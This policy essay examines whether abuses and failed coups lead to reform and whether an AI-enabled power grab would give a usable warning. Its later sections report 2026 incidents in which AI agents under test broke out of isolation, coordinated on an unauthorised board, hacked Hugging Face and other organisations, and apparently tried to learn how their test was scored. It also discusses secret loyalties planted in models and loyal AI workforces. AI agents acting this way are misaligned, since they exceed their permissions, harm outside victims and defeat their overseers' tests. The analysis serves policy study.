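The independent prosecutor was the reform that responded most directly to Watergate, and it lasted 21 years. Republicans came to resent it during the investigation of the Iran arms sales, in which Lawrence Walsh charged 14 people and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of them. Democrats turned against it when Kenneth Starr's inquiry into a property deal led to Bill Clinton's impeachment on charges arising from an affair. Congress let the law expire in 1999, after Starr himself had testified against renewing it. Special counsels now work under Justice Department regulations, which a later attorney general can rewrite. The Ethics in Government Act's rules on financial disclosure remain in force.

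Inspectors general lost protection more abruptly. The 1978 Act let presidents remove them but required an explanation to Congress. In 2020 Trump removed or replaced four permanent and acting inspectors general in two months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give detailed reasons specific to each case, in addition to the 30 days' notice already required.

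On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice, in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports that the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for a fuller explanation and had received no answer eight months later. Eight of the inspectors sued. Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025) recounts that Judge Ana Reyes opened her September 2025 ruling with the story of Nixon's resignation and found that Trump had plainly broken the law.

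She still refused to reinstate anyone. According to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025), she reasoned that the president could send the notice and lawfully fire them all again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not an irreparable injury. By then, the Senate had confirmed a former adviser to the veterans secretary as inspector of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Trump also replaced the acting inspector at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an inquiry into staff cuts. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that by late July 2026, nearly 18 months after the dismissals, the court had granted no relief and the two sides were preparing further motions.

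Reyes had paused the case to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned two members of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired without claiming any misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, 6–3. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. In practice the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and would not let Trump fire one of its governors, as National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes. The Federal Trade Commission is much older than Watergate, but the Court's reasoning bears on the 1970s reforms. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the California Law Review, contrasts that reasoning with *Morrison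 v. Olson* (1988), in which the Court upheld the independent prosecutor and rejected the theory that all executive power belongs to the president alone. Congress would now face a much less sympathetic court if it tried to revive that office.

Lower-ranking officials have done better so far. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump dislikes, was fired in July 2025 by an email that cited only the Constitution and unspecified laws. According to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*, Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October 2026 that the dismissal broke the Civil Service Reform Act, also passed in 1978, and reinstated her retroactively with back pay. Her case differs from the inspectors' mainly because the civil service law requires a good reason for dismissal as well as a procedure, so the court could restore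 her job. The inspectors' law requires only notice and an explanation.

An appeals court reached a similar result in November over Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. After a Trump appointee dismissed the heads of several broadcasting networks in 2020, Congress required an advisory board to approve such removals. After Trump had fired six of the board's seven members, the administration tried in 2025 to remove Voice of America's director without asking the board. Three judges unanimously blocked the removal, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). They reasoned that the president keeps enough control because he can remove the board's members, who can remove the director. The full reform cycle, from the abuse to a court enforcing the new law against the next attempt, took about six years.

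These rulings may not last. *Slaughter* left the position of the civil service open, and Bednar (2026) worries about that silence in *Slaughter’s Silence*. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the same appeals court was considering removals from two more boards in mid-November. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that in early December a judge allowed a fired immigration judge to pursue a challenge much like Comey's.

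### What made reform possible, and what AI could remove

The 1970s reforms depended on surviving records, insiders who talked, independent courts and a Congress that the president's party did not control. AI threatens some of these conditions far more than others.

Insiders are the check that AI threatens most. Butterfield revealed the tapes, Felt guided the reporters, and a former army captain, Christopher Pyle, disclosed the files on protesters. Nixon needed a third official to fire Cox because the first two refused. An AI workforce loyal to one person, as Forethought describes, would include nobody like them. Still, human insiders were never very dependable. Many FBI agents worked on COINTELPRO, and none made it public in 15 years.

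The burglars who broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, were able to expose the bureau because it ran on paper. Headquarters had to send instructions to dozens of field offices, and each office kept copies, so a lightly guarded one held evidence about the whole organisation. A single AI system could write thousands of poison-pen letters in an afternoon without any field offices, and the person in charge of it could delete the instructions. Human officials destroy evidence too, as the CIA did in 2005 with 92 videotapes of interrogations. But AI could also make abuse easier to prove, since computer systems can log every command automatically. The logs would help investigators only if the abuser could not alter them, so in practice someone else has to hold a copy.

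AI could do less to make judges obedient, but it could make their rulings easier to ignore, because courts have no forces of their own. Nixon gave up the tapes when defiance would have brought near-certain impeachment and more resignations. A president whose police and officials were AI systems trained to obey him would have less to fear from resignations, though impeachment would remain a threat as long as Congress could act on it.

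Congress is the hardest of these to remove by technical means, because members owe their seats to voters. An abuser could use AI to spy on opponents, flood a campaign with propaganda or prosecute only the other side's donors, but would still have to win elections or stop holding them. But ordinary party loyalty can have much the same effect as removing Congress, without any AI. Democrats controlled both houses throughout Nixon's presidency, and enough Republicans turned against him in 1974 to make his removal likely. In 2025 and 2026 the president's party controlled both houses, and its leaders left the impoundment loophole open even though GAO had called the manoeuvre illegal and the details were public.

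## Do failed power grabs lead to reform?

Reactive adaptation has its best chance after a failed power grab. The abuse happened in public, so nobody has to uncover it, and the courts, parliament and press are still there to respond. Some countries have used that chance to make good reforms, but in others the attempt left democracy weaker because the people in charge afterwards sympathised with the plotters or wanted more power for themselves.

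| Attempt | Why it failed | Who went to prison | Which rule changed | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, February 1981 | The king and most generals backed the constitution | The leading officers | Firmer civilian command of the armed forces | Yes |
| United States, January 2021 | The vice president, state officials and judges would not help | Hundreds of rioters, but not Donald Trump | Electoral Count Reform Act (2022) | The law did, but the punishments did not |
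| Brazil, 2022–23 | The heads of the army and air force refused | Jair Bolsonaro, senior officers and many rioters | Congress reduced the penalties in 2026 | Undecided in early December 2026 |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Parliament voted it down while soldiers held back | Yoon Suk Yeol and several ministers | Limits on troops entering parliament (2025) | So far |
| Germany, November 1923 | Bavaria's army and police chiefs turned against it | Adolf Hitler, briefly | Nothing important | No: even the ban on his party soon ended |
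| Turkey, July 2016 | Most of the army stayed loyal and crowds resisted | The plotters and many other people | A much stronger presidency (2017) | Yes, to the president's benefit |

### Where repair followed

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards seized Spain's parliament. Many army officers still admired Franco's dictatorship, and General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets of Valencia. The plan depended on the other regional commanders joining, and several hesitated for hours. King Juan Carlos telephoned them, then appeared on television and ordered the army to defend the constitution. Tejero surrendered the next day.

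Nine months before the 1981 coup attempt, a military court had sentenced Tejero to seven months for planning a different coup, and he had returned to duty. The courts were much harsher after 1981. Tejero and Milans del Bosch got 30 years each. The military judges gave the third leader, General Alfonso Armada, only six years, but the civilian Supreme Court raised his sentence to 30. A 1984 law put the chiefs of staff clearly under the defence minister. The authorities uncovered another plot in October 1982, but no Spanish officers have openly attempted a coup since 1981.

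The United States changed the right rule, but the punishments did not last. After losing the 2020 election, Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' votes when Congress counted them on 6 January 2021. Pence refused, and a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and delayed the count for hours. The 1887 law on counting the votes was vague about the vice president's role. The Electoral Count Reform Act states that the role is purely ceremonial. It also requires a fifth of each house to back an objection to a state's votes, up from one member of each. In January 2025 Kamala Harris presided over the count of her own defeat without incident, but that did not test the law against a vice president who wanted to abuse the position.

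The Senate had voted 57–43 to convict Trump in his impeachment trial, ten short of the required two-thirds. Prosecutors dropped their criminal case over the election after he won in 2024. On his first day back in office, he pardoned about 1,500 people over the riot and shortened the sentences of 14 more. The Act survived partly because repealing it would require a vote of both houses, whereas a president can pardon federal offenders without Congress.

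Brazil went further and imprisoned the leader. Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The heads of the army and air force later testified that he had discussed with them a decree to overturn the result, and that they had refused to take part. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted him of leading a coup plot and sentenced him to 27 years and three months, as The Rio Times' *Brazil Lawmaker Sees Deal in Bolsonaro Law* (2026) recounts. Congress had already made attempting a coup a specific crime in 2021, in a bill that Bolsonaro himself signed.

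Brazil's next reform, by contrast, reduced the penalties for coup-related crimes. Congress passed the bill in December 2025, Lula vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto on 30 April 2026 by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate. According to the Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026), judges may no longer add together the sentences for attempting a coup and for trying to abolish democratic rule when both arise from the same events. Instead, they take the heavier sentence and increase it by between a sixth and a half. The law also cuts sentences by a third to two-thirds for people who joined a crowd without leading or financing it.

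Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the law a day after it took effect. In late November it was still unclear how much the law would shorten the sentence Bolsonaro was serving under house arrest. The full Supreme Court began voting on 4 December, with a deadline of 15 December, and Associated Press' *Brazil's Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's 27-year sentence* (2026) covers the opening of the case. An easier route was a pardon, which Bolsonaro's son Flávio had planned to grant as his first act as president, but Flávio lost to Lula on 25 October. According to Veja's *Vitória de Lula enterra planos de indulto para Bolsonaro* (2026), at least six of the court's ten current justices think such a pardon would be unconstitutional anyway. The same elections produced a right-leaning Congress, with many senators who want to impeach Supreme Court justices. So the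 punishment has depended on one presidential election and on judges who may themselves lose their positions.

South Korea's institutions responded fastest. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of armed soldiers and police to reach the chamber (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). They voted 190–0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

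The criminal cases were still under way two years later. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. According to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, he says the decree was a lawful use of his powers, and prosecutors asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027. A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his bodyguards to resist arrest, became final in July. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports a 30-year sentence for the former defence minister.

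The courts have not convicted everyone the new government accuses. In November 2026 the Supreme Court voted 9–3 to overturn the main conviction of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help. He stays in detention while a lower court reconsiders the case. News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) shows that the same decision confirmed that martial law had been unconstitutional and illegal. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the ruling party still called the decision a "judicial insurrection" and that some of its leaders threatened to impeach the chief justice. The party's reaction shows that the winners can also put pressure on judges.

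In July 2025 the Assembly changed the Martial Law Act so that soldiers and police may not enter parliament without the speaker's permission. A president who ignores the constitution could also ignore the new rule. It helps mainly by giving a reluctant officer a clear legal reason to refuse an order to enter.

### Where failure made things worse

On 8 November 1923 Hitler took over a Munich beer hall and forced Bavaria's leaders at gunpoint to support a march on Berlin. They abandoned him as soon as they were free, and the next day police fired on his column. The Munich judges who tried him in 1924 were openly sympathetic and gave him five years, the minimum for high treason, although he was already on probation for an earlier offence. Hitler was Austrian, and the law required the judges to deport foreigners convicted of treason, but they decided that it should not apply to someone who thought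 and felt like a German. He left prison that December. In January 1933 the president appointed him chancellor, and his government soon ended the republic using its emergency powers.

The German courts were lenient because they favoured the plotter, whereas Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had strong reasons to be severe. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army sent tanks onto the streets and bombed parliament. Most commanders stayed loyal, and Erdoğan used a video call to a television station to bring crowds out against the soldiers. About 250 people died resisting the coup. He called the uprising "a gift from God" because it gave him a reason to clean up the army. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, note that within days the purge went far beyond the army, as the government arrested judges and opposition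 politicians and dismissed thousands of university staff. Over the next two years, emergency decrees removed more than 125,000 public employees. In April 2017, during the state of emergency, 51% of voters approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president.

Kenya followed a similar course after junior air force men tried to overthrow President Daniel arap Moi in August 1982. Two months earlier, his government had made the country a one-party state by law, which helped provoke them. Moi detained opposition leaders, replaced the heads of the air force and police, and stopped parliament from demanding information from his office. He then called an early election to remove the allies of a powerful minister. Powell and colleagues consider the following decade Kenya's most authoritarian since independence.

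### What usually follows a failed coup

Spain's experience is unusual, while Kenya's is closer to the usual pattern in dictatorships. In 2016, however, Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell had reported more hopefully that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that an authoritarian regime would become a democracy. They argued that a narrow escape shows a ruler that he must reform or face another attempt.

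Powell later re-examined the evidence with Smith and Chacha, and they found that the result rested on 13 transitions to democracy. In six of them, a successful coup had also taken place recently. In another five, the dictator had left by some other route, such as mass protests or assassination. The remaining two were in Zambia and Madagascar. Madagascar's government had apparently begun its transition before the coup attempt, so only Zambia fits the theory well. Its president, Kenneth Kaunda, survived a coup attempt in June 1990, allowed other parties to compete and lost the election that followed.

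Their explanation is that a failed coup pushes a government further in the direction it had already chosen, because it exposes the government's opponents and gives it a reason to remove them. This can help democrats too. In Burkina Faso in 2015, the former dictator's guard unit tried to stop a planned election, but the regular army sided with protesters. Parliament quickly dissolved the unit, and the country held its election that November.

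Purges are easier to measure than democratisation. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) used records of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships between 1966 and 2016. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11% of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt. Holders of defence and foreign affairs posts were at greater risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Loyal veterans with minor jobs were no more likely than usual to be removed. *Replication of The Morning After* (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023) reran the analysis with different software and statistical models, and the findings largely held. The effect was not statistically significant in one version with a full set of controls, including measures of how rulers divide their armed forces to prevent coups.

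Dictators also tend to increase their personal control after a failed coup. Across 139 failed coups between 1946 and 2010, the typical score on a 0-to-1 index of a dictator's personal control over the security forces and the ruling party rose from about 0.37 to 0.50 in the two years after the attempt. Most of the increase was in control over the security forces.

The evidence on violence is less consistent. Curtice and Arnon, in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, studied coups from 1980 to 2015 and found that governments respected people's physical safety less after both successful and failed attempts, and that the effect lasted longer after failed ones. They suggest that rulers who survive a coup keep retaliating because they are unsure who was involved. But a simpler comparison of the calendar years before and after failed coups in dictatorships shows no statistically clear change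 in repression.

Nearly all this research concerns dictators under attack from their own officers. A dictator who survives such an attempt, as Moi did, controls the response. When a self-coup fails in a democracy, the leader loses, and parliament and the courts decide what happens next. An AI-enabled power grab by an elected president would be much more like the Korean case than the Kenyan one. The recent examples are few and their results differ, so no effect size from the coup literature carries over to them.

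### Why failures are a misleading sample

A list of failed power grabs leaves out the countries where the power grab succeeded and nobody could write reforms afterwards. Suppose ten presidents attempt self-coups, six succeed, and three of the four countries where they fail pass good laws. The reform rate is 75% among the failures but only 30% among all attempts. If AI raised the success rate to nine in ten, only one country in ten would reform, even if every failure led to reform.

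Fujimori's self-coup in Peru succeeded. A new Congress wrote a constitution that let him run for a second consecutive term, and he held power until 2000. Peruvian courts eventually imprisoned him, but only after his government had collapsed for other reasons.

Strong institutions may also explain both why a power grab fails and why reform follows. South Korea had a parliament willing to defy soldiers and a court willing to remove a president, which would have made good laws more likely even without the crisis. But Bokobza and colleagues point out that about half of all coup attempts fail, often partly because of accidents such as bad weather or a poor network connection. A country that survives by luck may have institutions no better than those of one where the coup succeeded.

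Plotters learn from failure too. Hitler concluded in prison that he would have to win power through elections. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in February 1992, left prison in 1994 when the government dropped the charges, and won the presidency in 1998. Both men gave up on seizing power suddenly and then dismantled democracy from inside, which is harder to catch through the reform cycle. Public trials make this kind of learning easier. Anyone who reads the Korean trial evidence can see that Yoon's troops arrived too late to stop the vote, and a future plotter would send them before announcing anything.

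### Attempts that failed because people refused

In all six cases in the table, the plotters needed help from people who withheld it. Automation could replace some of those people much more easily than others.

South Korea is the clearest case of a failed power grab that might have succeeded with obedient machines. The commander of the special forces testified that President Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out, and that he did not carry out the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that sealed the building on command would have kept the Assembly below the 151 members it needed, and martial law would have stayed in force. Spain's regional commanders and Brazil's service chiefs could similarly block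 a coup by refusing to take part, because the plotters had no other force, such as an automated army, to use instead.

Pence's refusal worked differently because Trump needed the holder of a particular office. Robots could not have given anyone else the right to preside over the count. The same applies to state election officials and judges. An AI-enabled plotter could still ignore them, threaten them or replace them with loyalists, but would lose the appearance of legality that Trump wanted from Pence. That loss matters most while human soldiers and officials are still deciding whom to obey.

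## Would an AI-enabled power grab be preceded by a usable warning?

Many people who work on AI risk hope for a warning shot, meaning a failed, partial or limited event that reveals a danger while institutions can still respond. Several AI accidents in 2026 fit this description and drew a great deal of political attention, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. An AI-enabled power grab would probably give a weaker warning than those accidents did, because the people behind it would try to hide it. A failed coup would be a very late warning, and the country might survive it only by luck.

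### How events change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the standard theory of "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The timing matters because officials have no chance to play the problem down before the public hears of it.

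In Birkland's account, a focusing event puts a problem on the political agenda, but whether the law changes depends heavily on whether organised experts are ready to use the attention. Seismologists and engineers used large earthquakes to argue for safer buildings. Nobody played the same role for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief money. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for about 14 years over who should pay for spills. It already had bills to work from, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

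For an event to produce reform, people have to see it, trace it to the right cause, understand what it implies and have a proposal ready. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 met all these conditions. The Soviet government said nothing at first, but two days later the radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and members it needed to draft treaties, and within five months governments had adopted one on early notice of nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. The Covid pandemic was far deadlier, but scientists still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory, so it is hard to use as an argument for stricter laboratory rules.

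People can also see a warning and fail to understand it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and managers had gradually accepted the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people also knew about the hazards before Chernobyl, Bhopal and other famous disasters, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Their examples are all disasters, so they can't show how often organisations heed a warning and prevent one.

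### Would an AI accident be enough?

Optimists about warning shots think AI risk will stay abstract for most people until something goes wrong. They expect weak systems to fail before strong ones, so the first accidents should be survivable. An accident also gives engineers a failure to study, much as crash investigations have made flying safer. Some optimists doubt that anyone has to die first, since governments took nuclear weapons seriously before the first test. Politicians also have a personal reason to worry about power grabs, because they would be among the first to lose their positions.

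Sceptics reply that the meaning of an accident is rarely obvious. Suppose an AI system running equipment in several hospitals killed some patients. People might at first blame a power cut or a faulty update, and many would have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. A near miss can even reassure people, because nothing terrible happened. If criminals used AI to attack a power grid, governments might respond by buying more AI to defend it.

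A further argument is that a disaster would not slow an AI race even if everyone understood it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who are racing to deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, and the follower can expect these payoffs:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI that works, and π is the chance that it is safe. D is each side's loss in a disaster, I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the prize. The disaster term is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better.

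Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), V is 20, I is 10, D is 100 and the chance of safety is 80%. The leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each side would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would be twice as bad, the leader expects to lose 34 and the follower 40, so leading is still better by 6. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

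The result depends on what people learn from the warning. If it halved both sides' estimate of the chance of safety to 40%, the same formulas would give the leader a loss of 62 and the follower a loss of 60, and neither would want to go first. But Tan finds that a warning could speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The model starts with the race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which covers the earlier decision about whether to race. In that model, both sides can hold back if the harm from the feared disaster outweighs the benefit of being first.

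In Tan's model, a warning shot slows the race only if it changes the payoffs. A regulator could make a company deposit a large sum before deployment and keep the money if the company deployed without an independent safety certificate. Or a treaty could guarantee the loser a share of the winnings. Both remedies need governments to act, so they depend on whether legislatures respond to warnings.

The incentives are worse for power grabs. The argument about racing assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally, but a successful power grab benefits whoever carries it out. Proof that AI could help to overthrow a government would frighten most people but might encourage a few to try it before their rivals did.

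### The accidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

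Other cases soon came to light. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth case in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further disclosures that month from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites.

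The Hugging Face break-in was a fairly good test of the theory. The victim noticed the attack, and OpenAI's finding settled who was responsible within days. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might exceed their instructions, so an explanation was available. There were also proposals for a response. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal AI law on 4 June, five weeks before the break-in. But the attack did little harm that ordinary people could feel, and it caused no power cuts or petrol shortages.

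### What the companies and the president did

The companies acted first. Axios reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. Calls for restraint grew, including an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay but announced no similar commitments. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later said it would not release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra.

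This counts against the strictest reading of Tan's argument, because OpenAI slowed down without a binding promise from its rivals. It may fit a looser reading, because the embarrassment and legal risk from the break-in fell on OpenAI and not on its competitors, which is something like the private cost that Tan recommends. But a company can end a pause whenever it likes. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves that judgement with OpenAI. Agreeing on a slowdown is also legally risky. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating one.

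On 29 September President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent external auditors and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. Many legislators would have put similar terms into a bill, but the accord is voluntary, so no court or regulator can penalise a company for ignoring it.

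### What Congress did

Two senators tried to pass safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Two months after the break-in, the two men still disagreed about whether Congress knew enough to write a rule.

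Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the other bill on 29 September, the day of the accord. Its sponsor, the Democrat Mark Warner, promised to try again (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled. Cruz said that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

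The Democrats won both houses on 3 November, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills and land rather than rogue agents.

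The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Trahan and others as cosponsors. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would also stop states from adding their own obligations in these areas.

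On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that it would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. The existing bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat supported the bill.

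At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The company pauses, the promises about evaluators and the accord were all voluntary. In September, California's governor signed two binding laws, one that sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in cannot have been the original reason for them. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, but it has relied on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

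Five months is too short to call this a failure. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, and the reforms of the 1970s took two to eight years from exposure. So far, the accidents have affected the agenda much as Birkland would expect. Repeated disclosures also seem to have increased concern during the autumn rather than making people used to them. But if AI's abilities keep growing at their recent pace, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems far more capable than those that broke into Hugging Face.

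### A different kind of danger

In all these cases, AI systems did things their developers had not asked them to do, whereas in an AI-enabled power grab they would be doing what somebody wanted. A lawmaker who has learned only from the 2026 accidents could therefore write rules that do little about a power grab.

Kennedy's off switch is an example. He stressed that the companies, not the government, would control it. That makes sense if the danger is an AI system that nobody can stop, but the switch would be useless if the head of the company were the plotter. Incident reports from developers have the same weakness. They work when a company is embarrassed by an accident and wants to show that it is dealing with the problem, but a plotter would not file one.

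Some responses could make a power grab easier. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but if the company keeps using the model internally, its executives gain the exclusive access that Forethought warns about in its report on coups. A government that took over the most powerful models after an accident would give its own officials the same exclusive access.

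The accidents still showed lawmakers that large numbers of AI agents can work together on an attack without a human approving each step, and that a leading company did not immediately know what its own systems had done. Someone plotting a power grab could exploit both. But politicians have to make that connection themselves, and most of the debate in 2026 was about losing control of AI.

### Who would notice, and who could prove it?

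Hugging Face could announce the break-in because it was a separate company with its own computers. The Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl for long because instruments in Sweden picked up the radiation. In both cases, someone outside the responsible organisation could detect what had happened, but many parts of a power grab would stay inside organisations that the plotters control.

| | AI agents attack another company | A company head plants a secret loyalty | A leader uses loyal AI against opponents |
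|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice first | The victim | An employee or an outside auditor | The opponents |
| Who holds the records | The developer | The plotter's company | The plotter's officials |
| Who would investigate | The developer and outside experts | Auditors whom the company lets in | Inspectors and prosecutors whom the leader may be able to fire |
| What people would dispute | How dangerous it was | Whether anyone did it on purpose | Whether it was legal |

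A secret loyalty would be the hardest to detect. If an auditor found one, the company could blame a mistake in training, and many people would believe it after a year in which several developers admitted that their systems had misbehaved by accident. Investigators would need the company's internal messages and training records to prove intent. Outside evaluators might see some of these, but the company could keep them from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

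Employees are a better source of warnings, at least while companies still need staff. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests to keep releases on schedule. The public did learn of this, but only after the accidents.

A head of government could hide much less. Victims of selective audits or prosecutions would know about them, and so would their lawyers. But the leader's supporters would say the targets were criminals, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether an AI system had chosen them for their politics. The leader might also fire official investigators, as Trump did with 17 inspectors general in 2025. AI-written propaganda could then bury a true report under many false ones.

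Open attempts are the exception. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, it was immediately clear what had happened and who was responsible. A clumsy AI-assisted attempt of this kind may well come before a competent one, because there are nearly 200 countries, leaders often misjudge their chances, and governments with limited access to AI might try anyway. An attempt in one country could give parliaments elsewhere the clear example they now lack.

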